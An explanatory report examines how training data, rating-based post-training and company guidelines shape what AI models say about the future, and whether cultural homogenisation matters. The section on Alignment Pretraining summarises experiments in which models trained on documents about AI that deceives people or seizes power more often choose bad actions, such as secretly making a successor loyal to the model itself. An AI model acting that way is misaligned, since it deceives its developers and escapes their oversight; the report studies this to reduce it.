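English's share of open-web writing about AI's future depends heavily on *r* and could be anywhere from a quarter to well over half. For Llama, *r* hardly matters, because English would still supply 86% of its training text on the subject even if other languages discussed AI's future twice as often as English does.

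Researchers could measure *r*, at least for news, using *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of about 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, some 507 million of them in English. It identifies a country for most articles, so a researcher could count stories about AI's future from Nigeria or India separately from American ones, even when all are in English. But news doesn't include novels, philosophy or most government strategies.

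### Training models on well-behaved and badly behaved AI

The most direct evidence that writing about AI affects a model comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They wanted to know whether models that learn from many descriptions of dangerous AI come to behave like the AI in those descriptions, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment. (A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers or users don't want.)

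The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

One version of the model was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most writing about AI. The list flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining text, but it was deliberately broad and also caught villains such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so that figure is a poor measure of how much people write about AI. The last two versions were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of new documents written by other AI models. For one version, these documents described AI systems that deceived people or seized power, and for the other, they described AI systems that faced the same temptations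 and behaved well. The documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like 2,671 of these. The researchers took the other 1,503 from a textbook, with no matching documents, to test whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

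| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI writing removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that gloomy writing makes models worse is weaker. A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% may partly reflect random choice. The extra documents about bad AI also made no difference to scores on the textbook questions. But removing ordinary writing about AI lowered both scores, which suggests that existing writing has some effect.

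All four models then went through the same post-training, with example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action in 34% of cases, while the model that had learned about well-behaved AI chose it in 9%. The harm from the gloomy documents disappeared, and the model trained on them ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily once a model has a clear idea of it. A post about the project on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that further training on harmless material moved models part of the way back to their scores before post-training.

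Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining, or even the last hundredth, achieved most of the improvement.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a larger test with weaker results. Researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini on some of the same documents, then taught them to reason through mathematics and coding problems. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models still differed in the expected order, but by less. In more realistic conversations, good and bad documents mostly led to similar behaviour, and in tests where the models worked as agents, neither kind made a clear difference. OpenAI used fewer documents and added them only near the end of pretraining, so including such text throughout pretraining could still have a stronger effect. But the results suggest that the fall to 9% depends partly on how closely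 the test resembles the documents.

### From behaviour to imagined futures

Tice and colleagues measured what a model does when it plays an AI, not what it expects AI to do to the world. A model could refuse to deceive anyone and still write that AI will leave most people unemployed. Claude wrote their questions from English-language texts on AI safety, including Anthropic's blog posts and *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI that escapes its developers' control. The documents therefore varied how AI behaves within one tradition's story. The four versions don't show what happens when a model learns more about village cooperatives, state planning or machines as kin.

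The researchers have released all four models, so a first test would be easy. Someone could ask each one to describe the world in 2050 and count how often AI takes over, serves people or hardly appears. If the model trained on text about well-behaved AI described happier futures than the others, the same text would be shaping both its behaviour and its forecasts.

To test whether a regional tradition can shape a model's answers, researchers would have to add text from that tradition to the model's training. They could copy a nearly finished model several times and train one copy on essays promising abundance through growth, another on African writing about who owns the data and the minerals, and another on Chinese writing about state-led development. A control copy would get the same amount of text from the same places on unrelated subjects. Since adding text late in training worked for Tice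 and colleagues, each copy might need only about a billion extra tokens, a tiny fraction of a full training run.

Each set of documents should exist in both English and Chinese, so that the researchers can separate the effect of an idea from that of its language. After identical post-training, every copy of the model would answer the same open questions, and coders would label the answers blind. Some questions should cover subjects missing from the documents, to test whether the model has learned more than a few phrases. For example, if the documents on ownership covered only mining and data centres, it would pass this test if its answers also began to discuss who owns an AI tutor.

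Like any experiment that only adds text, this would not show why existing models answer as they do.

### What novels add

Fiction is a plausible source of models' ideas about AI, since many stories are about intelligent machines. Roland and So cite a finding that about a third of the books in LLaMA's training data were fiction. But the amount of fiction is small compared with the amount of web text. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) lists 1.28 billion tokens for BookCorpus, a collection of novels, and 600 billion for one filtered web corpus.

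Roland and So tested what novels contribute by training two copies of BERT, a small Google model from 2018, on two billion words each. One copy learned only from English Wikipedia, while the other learned from Wikipedia and novels in a ratio of three to one. Each copy then had to guess words hidden in texts that neither had seen. In novels, the copy trained partly on novels was right 66% of the time, compared with 54% for the other. In Wikipedia articles, the copy trained partly on novels was slightly worse overall, but better at words such as "she", "you", "could" and "would".

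The copy of the model trained on Wikipedia wrote statements about elections, birds' nests and hit singles, while the copy trained on novels wrote dialogue or described what characters noticed and felt. Roland and So also looked for the passages where novels had most improved that second copy's predictions. Every one contained several characters, and nearly all came from a turning point in the story.

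BERT is far simpler than a modern chatbot, and these novels were mostly romance, fantasy and other popular genres, so the experiment is not direct evidence about AI in fiction. But it fits the idea that a pretrained model resembles an author who can write many characters. An AI that hides its motives until a crisis is the kind of character a model learns to write from novels. *Special Persona Training*, an informal progress report, starts from the claim that most training sets contain many stories in which AI goes insane or betrays humanity, and describes mildly positive results from an attempt to offset them.

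However, the chatbots Lantta tested hardly ever wrote about rebellious machines when asked about 2050, as they presumably would if fiction strongly shaped forecasts. Novels may influence a model's predictions of how an AI character will behave more than its descriptions of the world in general, which can imitate magazine articles and consultants' reports. Tice and colleagues' main results can't settle this, because their filter removed fiction and factual writing about AI together.

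### Why common ideas come up first

A rare idea can appear in the training text but not in the model's answers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews several reasons for this, which apply at different stages.

The first is practice. During pretraining, the model gets a penalty at each step that depends on the probability *p* it gave to the word that actually came next:

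penalty = −log *p*

Training adjusts the model to reduce its average penalty for poor predictions. An idea that appears in 100,000 documents prompts about a thousand times as many adjustments as one that appears in 100, and later training on common material can overwrite what the model learned from the rare one. The model can also lower its average penalty by making safe guesses. If most texts about an African country's future go on to mention mobile phones and investment, it does well to predict those, even if a few texts describe *ujamaa*.

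Another loss can happen when the model writes. Many systems use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely next words until their probabilities add up to a set limit, such as 90%, and discards the rest. Suppose a model is finishing the sentence "In 2050, most decisions about AI are made by" and gives these probabilities, treating each phrase as one word:

| Continuation | Before | After a 90% cut-off |
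|---|---|---|
| governments | 50% | 54% |
| companies | 30% | 33% |
| experts | 12% | 13% |
| village councils | 5% | 0% |
| elders | 3% | 0% |

The model has learned that village councils might decide, and it would write so once in 20 answers if the cut-off didn't always exclude the phrase. A prompt that mentions a village could make the phrase likely enough to pass the cut-off, which would help explain why models can discuss traditions they leave out by default.

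Larger models retain more of the rare material, as Badhe and colleagues acknowledge. This helps when a user asks about Rodney's theory of underdevelopment, but it may not lead a model to include the theory when the user hasn't mentioned it. Even a model that retained every text perfectly would still give the common answer most of the time, because that answer is the most likely continuation. Collecting more African writing addresses gaps in what a model retains, while changing how it selects among continuations addresses its tendency to repeat the common answer.

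### Does more English text mean English-language futures?

The simplest explanation of models' answers is that they learn mostly from English text and so describe the futures that English speakers imagine. Some evidence supports this. Takase and Honda found that models' scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of Japanese text in their training, rather than with their total training. On one set of quiz questions, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters scored 52%, while a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 more than ten times its size scored 27%.

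But that Japanese model, Sarashina2.2, learned from text that was about 74% English, much like Qwen and Gemma. It differed in how much Japanese it was trained on, an estimated 2.3 trillion tokens compared with 144 billion for Qwen2.5. A large share of English doesn't prevent a model from learning about another culture if it also gets enough text in that culture's language. However, these questions tested factual knowledge and didn't measure what a model says unprompted.

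Models from Chinese developers complicate the explanation in a similar way. If Takase and Honda's estimate is right, Qwen 3 learned from more than three times as much English as Chinese. That would help explain why Chinese models' English answers about AI risk and AI careers look so much like American ones. But the share of Chinese in Qwen's training text is more than five times the share in Common Crawl, so a shortage of Chinese text can hardly be the whole reason.

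A text's language doesn't show where its ideas come from either. A Hindi translation of Altman's essays counts as Hindi, *AI 2041* counts as English, and Qing Yuan's essay counts as Chinese even where it borrows I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". Swahili or Zulu translations of the African news reports that Nkoala and colleagues and DW Akademie criticised would make a corpus more linguistically diverse without adding a different imagined future.

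Machine-written text makes it even harder to trace where a model's view of the future came from. Wilson and colleagues report that about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to pretrain Microsoft's Phi-4 came from other AI models. If developers ask a model for a million Hindi essays about the future, they may get its default answers in Hindi, and the next model would learn these as examples of how people write in Hindi. But Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI were also machine-written, and they changed a model's behaviour because the researchers had specified what should happen in them. Developers could use the same method to add futures that are rare online, though they would need people from the traditions behind those futures to check that the essays weren't just the default answers with local names.

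## What do later training and company guidelines add?

Post-training mostly selects among the futures a model could already describe after pretraining. It makes a model's answers more alike and probably more hopeful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidelines for their models also contain visions of the future, but there is little evidence that these visions shape what models say about 2050.

### Why ratings favour the most common view

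Developers usually begin post-training by training the model on example answers. People or other AI models then compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model to write more like the preferred ones. They also penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which stops it from writing nonsense that happens to score well.

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this preference in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters in a public dataset had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more predictable answer in each pair more helpful. Predictable text is often clearer, so this preference may not be pure bias.

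This preference can strongly affect how raters choose between two forecasts for 2050, since they can't check which is right. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that forcing them to choose can hide their uncertainty.

If raters think several answers are equally good apart from their familiarity, then in theory training changes the probability of each one like this:

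new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Whenever α is above zero, γ is above 1, so the most common answer becomes more likely and the others, taken together, become less likely.

Suppose 60% of the training texts about AI and work describe a future in which AI makes most people richer, 40% describe one in which it enriches only its owners, and the pretrained model reproduces this split. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another. With α = 0.57 and an invented β of 0.1, γ is 6.7. The odds in favour of the first future rise from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, so it appears in 94% of answers.

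| Penalty (β) | γ | Most people get richer | Only owners get richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rating | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 12.4 | 99% | 1% |

Rarer views are reduced much more. If the texts had been split 57%, 38% and 5% among three views, the third would appear about once in 13 million answers at β = 0.1. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because real training doesn't follow the formula this exactly and the estimates of α are based on average predictability per token. But they show that a view can almost disappear even if no rater disagrees with it. The same process might have drawn the models in Kauk's survey towards 10%, if that was the most familiar estimate of extinction risk in their training text.

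Using AI raters may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a finding that AI raters also favor text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

### How much variety models lose

The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its Olmo 3 models from each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions with 7 billion parameters to find out at which stages the answers become less varied. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and contested questions, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety remained after each stage.

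| Version | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (skips the first two stages) | – | – | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety before preference training began. The 2.3 million example answers it was trained on came from only two AI models, while the Instruct model's came from more sources. Ratings are therefore only part of the explanation, and training on a narrow set of examples can reduce variety just as much. The Think model's variety fell even more, by 78%, on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics.

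Some of this loss is welcome, because post-training also removes wrong answers. In creative writing, both finished models lost 63% of their variety, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons. That figure may be too high if AI judges favor predictable text. The models' vocabulary stayed as varied or became more varied, while their answers became more alike in meaning. Someone who asks twice about 2050 could easily get the same future in different words and not notice.

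Other studies differ on which stage reduces variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that variety fell at every stage in an earlier Olmo model, while *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Narrowing isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the human-written or other text it is supposed to match.

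Much of the lost variety also seems to remain in the models. *Verbalized Sampling* recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety in creative writing by asking models for several pieces with a probability for each.

### Similar answers from different companies

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this problem. It tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, and reports 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

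When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and their advertisements for a phone case shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

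For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, they found that 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

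The original study also has no human answers, and people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *StoryScope* by using published fiction. They derived a prompt from each of 10,272 human stories and had five newer models, two of them Chinese, write from the same prompts. The models' stories were similar in features such as plot and the order of events, while the human stories varied more. The models tended to write tidy plots and over-explain their themes, while people wrote more morally ambiguous characters. Five of every six stories came from models, which may make the human ones look more unusual than they are. Still, these stories are better evidence than the time metaphors that models write more uniformly than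 people.

Neither study shows why models from rival companies converge. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and AI-written training text as possible reasons. The 60/40 example suggests another. If two companies start with similar web text and both use raters who like familiar answers, both models will move towards the same majority view, even if one company's raters live in China and the other's in the United States. This could help explain why DeepSeek's futures in Lantta's study looked so American.

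### Where the raters come from

Developers publish little about their raters. An exception is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues about InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. But OpenAI wrote their instructions and selected them partly for how well their ratings agreed with those of its own researchers, so the raters' national backgrounds may have little influence on a model's outlook.

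In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), Ryan, Held and Yang compared open models before and after post-training. The models became better at several languages, but their survey answers moved closer to Americans' opinions, relative to those of people in several other countries. These models are now old, and the survey questions weren't about AI's future.

Developers who want to adapt a model to another language often start from English material. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (Nissim, 2026) describes several Italian models built by training Meta's mostly English LLaMA on machine-translated instructions. One example, in which someone orders a Bloody Mary in a bar at 7:30 in the morning, does not match what Italians usually have for breakfast. If a user asks such a model about the future in Italian, its answer could reflect very little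 of Italian culture.

*compar:IA* (2026) describes a public website through which the French government collects ratings from people who chat in French. These ratings could show whether French raters prefer different futures. But they have their own biases, since people may choose an answer for its style or speed.

### A possible source of the optimism

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek simulate group chats between people with different jobs. The simulated people were more positive and disagreed less than human participants in two collections of real chats. In tests with one model, groups of more than five became more cheerful as they grew.

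The researchers then found that in two widely used sets of ratings, PRISM and UltraFeedback, the preferred answers were more positive than the rejected ones. A model trained on such ratings could learn to write more cheerfully about everything, including 2050. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. The human chats were also between paid strangers, and a program that scores positive words can't distinguish politeness from hope. Two models built for reasoning, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the others. Many newer models also reason before answering, so they may write less rosy futures than Lantta's did.

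Another of their results points to pretraining instead. When the models invented the participants, 27% to 62% had professional jobs, compared with 10% of the world's workers. Farm workers and labourers make up 40% of the real workforce but at most 6% of the invented one. Books show a similar imbalance, so a model could leave farmers out of its imagined future even if raters don't dislike them. In a large collection of digitised books, professionals account for 52% of the mentions of occupations, and farm workers and labourers for less than 2%.

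### The futures in company guidelines

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, the company says its mission is to ensure that the world safely moves through the transition to transformative AI. It hopes that AI will compress decades of scientific and economic progress into years, defeat diseases, make energy clean and abundant, and lift billions out of poverty. This is close to the future in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Anthropic most wants to avoid a global takeover, either by AI or by a group of people using it, including Anthropic's own staff.

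Anthropic justifies building a technology it considers dangerous by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. It concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. In this vision, humanity will probably build powerful AI, and the main question is how.

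In a 2025 version of its equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI describes its mission as making sure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It also wants to prevent serious harm and to protect itself from legal and reputational damage. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI wants the transition to AGI to be gradual and "democratically legible", so that people and institutions have time to adapt. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the company's summary, which lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

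Both companies treat AGI or something like it as the central event of the future, and "humanity" as its beneficiary. Both also want people to stay in control of AI, but neither starts from the possibility that a particular community might decide to live without it.

On contested questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, use neutral language and generally keep its opinions on divisive topics to itself. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people with very different values. Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic also worries that nudging them all towards one view could have an outsized effect on society. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks it to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

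OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, had similar defaults, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that a later version also prohibited models from steering users through selective emphasis. OpenAI gives intellectual freedom as a reason for its approach in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

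These rules work best when a model identifies a question as contested. A question about abortion is clearly contested, but "What will the world look like in 2050?" may seem like a request for information. A model could also follow the rules by balancing Altman's hopes against MIRI's fears, and leave out everyone who thinks the main problem is who owns the data centres. Taken literally, a ban on selective emphasis would cover that omission, but a model can follow the ban only if it detects what is missing.

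The guidelines can't explain most of the evidence about models' default futures. Lantta collected answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, but not Claude, a year before Anthropic published its new constitution. OpenAI's Spec applied only to ChatGPT, yet Gemini and DeepSeek described similar futures. Companies also can't be sure that training on a guideline works. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

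### How to separate the two stages

The table gives the more likely explanation for several features of models' answers, although no study has tested these explanations on questions about AI's future.

| Feature | Better explained by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar themes, such as very long lives and loss of control | Pretraining | Raters mostly choose between themes the model has already learned |
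| Few farmers and labourers | Pretraining | Books rarely mention them either |
| Little variety between answers | Post-training | Pretrained models are much more varied |
| Hopeful tone | Post-training, probably | Raters prefer more positive answers |
| Brief remarks about ethics or balance | Post-training, probably | Developers reward harmless and even-handed answers |
| Missing regional traditions | Both | They are rare in the text, and ratings can make them rarer |

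Researchers could test this by collecting imagined futures from every published version of a model such as Olmo 3. Since a pretrained model only continues documents, each version would complete the same openings, such as the first line of a magazine article about 2050, a sermon or a government report. The finished versions would also answer an ordinary question, to show how much the chat format matters. Coders would label the texts blind and record how many were too garbled to use, because some of the variety in a pretrained model's output is nonsense.

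If half of the pretrained model's futures were hopeful and 90% of the finished model's were, post-training would be responsible for most of the optimism. If 90% of the pretrained model's futures were already hopeful, the optimism would come from the pretraining text. If a theme such as local ownership appeared in 5% of the pretrained model's futures and none of the finished model's, post-training would have suppressed a theme the model had learned. Testing the versions in between would show whether the training on example answers or the preference training had suppressed it.

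This comparison wouldn't show whether the raters' nationality matters. To test that, researchers could have people in Kenya and the United States rate the same pairs of futures, then train two copies of a model that had finished the example stage, one on each group's choices. If both copies ended up describing the same future, the raters' shared preference for familiar text would matter more than their nationality.

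## Does it matter if one region's futures dominate the answers?

The dominance of one region's futures matters most when people ask what future they should want, because evidence alone can't settle that. When they ask what will probably happen, a one-sided answer does harm mainly if it is wrong or overconfident, or if people act on it in ways that close off alternatives. Experiments show that AI models can change what people write and what they think about some political and moral questions, but no study appears to have shown that a model's descriptions of the future change people's beliefs about AI's future.

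Researchers have given three main arguments for concern, and each makes assumptions about both models and people.

| Argument | What models do | How people respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling expectations | Describe much the same future to many people | They think it likely and plan for it | That future becomes more likely |
| Aspirational harm | Leave out or distort futures that a group might want | They rely on models for ideas about their lives and societies | They find it harder to imagine anything else |
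| Hegemony | Present one group's outlook as neutral | They accept it without noticing that it is an outlook | Other futures seem unrealistic |

Fair evidence supports the assumptions about models, since their answers are often alike and leave out many regional traditions by default. There is much less evidence about how people respond.

### Expectations that help to make themselves true

Sociologists have long argued that expectations about a technology affect how it develops. If investors, engineers and ministers all expect an AI tutor in every classroom, they will fund, build and regulate AI tutors, and a school that wanted smaller classes may find that the money has been spent. But Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, note that expectations can also cause alarm and demands for regulation. A forecast that AI will destroy jobs could speed up the losses or lead to a law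 that prevents them. Expectations therefore help bring about the predicted future only if people adapt to it instead of resisting it.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people adapt to an AI's predictions about their own behaviour. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI expected them to leave Box A behind. In fact, the "AI" wasn't predicting anything. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Even so, between 41% and 45% of these participants took only Box B, compared with 15% to 26% of those who thought a random device had decided what was in it.

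In a five-round version, the fake AI made the same prediction every time, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their behaviour. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but some of the rise may be ordinary learning. It came from the group in which the AI always predicted people would take both boxes. Box B was therefore always empty, so anyone who chose it alone earned nothing and had a good reason to switch.

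People in these studies were also making choices about a few dollars, not about what society should build. The effect is not unique to AI either, since a human expert's prediction influenced people somewhat more than an AI's did in scenarios about everyday decisions, such as a job interview.

### Scenarios for governments and companies

A health ministry that expects robot doctors can do much more to bring them about than an individual can, so self-fulfilling expectations are more plausible where organisations use models to plan. Many organisations practise scenario planning, which *Polyscene* (2026) describes as preparing for several credible futures rather than forecasting which one will happen. For example, one planning group considered a future in which oil producers restricted supply and another in which growth continued without a crisis.

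The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, reports a survey of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63% of these users developed scenarios with it. About half of the experts used off-the-shelf tools. The most common were Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all from American companies. DeepSeek was used by 7%. The respondents came from three professional networks, so they may use AI more than other planners.

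Most of them used it for early research, and some asked it to look for blind spots in their own thinking, which could widen the range of futures they considered. But many complained of biased results, and some said AI relied on existing knowledge and struggled to look ahead. Soon after ChatGPT's release, *Three ways ChatGPT could support strategic foresight*, from the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, similarly warned that the chatbot's scenarios stay close to the futures people already expect.

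Governments have tried using models this way anyway. In *Human machine collaboration for strategy foresight*, Picavet, Maroni and colleagues report that an Australian state government's pilot project using language models to help write scenarios showed promise. *Instant scenarios*, a guide from the OECD's public-sector innovation team (OPSI), explains how to produce scenarios prompt by prompt and tells readers to check them for bias, because scenarios should "reveal and challenge assumptions, not reinforce them".

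None of this shows that a government has adopted a model's imagined future as policy. Human planners have biases too, and according to *Polyscene*, the evidence that scenario planning counters them is mixed. Smaller organisations and public bodies seldom do structured scenario planning, so without a chatbot many of them might have no scenarios at all. The greater risk is that ministries in different countries ask the same few models and each believes it has reached its conclusions independently.

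### Losing the means to imagine another life

In *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, Fazelpour and Magnani (2025) argue that people work out what they could become partly from the stories, images and concepts around them. AI systems now supply many of these. If the systems offer a narrow or distorted selection, some people will find it harder to imagine other lives and societies, or ways of reaching them. Fazelpour and Magnani call this aspirational harm.

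This harm differs from stereotyping because even a flattering picture can cause it. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an AI careers adviser that encourages girls to become scientists by showing them successful women, all of whom succeeded by being tough enough to thrive among men. The adviser doesn't insult anyone, but a girl who isn't tough in that way may conclude that science is not for her.

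Fazelpour and Magnani's example of a whole society's future comes from Iran, where schoolgirls were central to the 2022 protests against compulsory hijab and other restrictions. The researchers used ChatGPT to request pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, of Iranian girls in front of their school in 2040. The pictures were full of new technology, such as drones and holographic tablets, but showed little social or political change. The system had expanded the short request into a long description that included self-cleaning uniforms and hijabs with interactive displays, but not a school where girls choose whether to wear a hijab.

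Fazelpour and Magnani call this an informal test and don't claim to know what caused the pattern. They didn't compare the pictures with human artists' work. A girl in a free Iran might still choose to wear a hijab, so a single picture of one would prove little, but hijabs in picture after picture are stronger evidence.

The argument also assumes that people need ready-made stories to imagine a future. Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with 60 university students in Budapest give this some support. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots. The students described bad futures easily, often drawing on *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, but their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, such as better healthcare and education. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that the students had plenty of stories about disaster but few about things going well. This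 is plausible, but the interviews can't rule out that disasters are easier to describe.

A chatbot's cheerful picture of 2050 might be an improvement for these students, since it would give them a detailed positive future to accept or reject. It would be harmful if everyone received the same one. To show this harm, researchers would have to find that people imagine fewer kinds of future after using a chatbot, and nobody appears to have tested this for futures with AI.

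### When one outlook passes for common sense

The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, writing in prison in the 1920s and 1930s, asked why people accept a social order that mostly benefits others. Part of his answer was hegemony, in which a dominant group's outlook becomes so familiar that everyone else regards it as common sense. Because people then consent to the order, the group needs less force to maintain it.

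Peter applies this to language models in *The Politics of Homogeneity*, a 2026 conference abstract. Peter argues that developers' design choices make models' answers alike, and that those answers carry a particular group's worldview to users everywhere. In Peter's account, the answers then draw attention and investment towards a few "futures worth building", the rest are dismissed as noise, and people eventually see that worldview as the only sensible one. Zuckerman (2025), in *Gramsci's Nightmare*, also connects AI with the automation of cultural hegemony.

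The abstract contains no data. Studies of the similarity between models' answers support the first step of its argument, although some overstated it. The final step is the hardest to test, because people who have absorbed an outlook as common sense won't report that anyone persuaded them. The argument could also become impossible to refute if its supporters count agreement as consent and disagreement as resistance to hegemony. A fair test would follow similar people who do and don't use chatbots. If Peter is right, the chatbot users should gradually see fewer futures as realistic and become more likely to describe the remaining ones as neutral facts.

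### How models change what people write and think

The best evidence that a model can make people from one culture write more like those from another comes from *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). The researchers asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half of them received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, like email autocomplete.

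| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American texts (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a classifier identified the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |

The emails are especially interesting because they mention few foods or festivals that would reveal the writer's country. The suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Indians who described the festival of Diwali without AI mentioned details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who used AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

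Some convergence was inevitable, since the model supplied about half of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. Americans' essays also became more like each other. But the suggestions moved Indians' writing towards unaided American writing more than they moved Americans' writing towards Indians'. The evidence that the suggestions changed people's preferences is much weaker. With only 24 Indians in one group and 36 in the other, the drop from 54% to 44% could easily be chance.

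Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed, but a change in people's writing can matter even if their opinions stay the same. A Kenyan journalist who accepts a few suggestions while writing about AI could publish a more American article without changing her mind, and her readers would see only the article.

Other experiments did find changes of opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side, and it influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting effects from short conversations. It also cites a study in which biased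 writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after researchers had warned them about the bias.

The closest evidence on beliefs about AI comes from *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, either about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. Many of the proposals concerned chatbots, such as how human they should seem and which sources they should use. After discussing these, 44% of people said their views had changed, and answers moved by an average of 1.3 points in either direction on a scale from 0 to 10.

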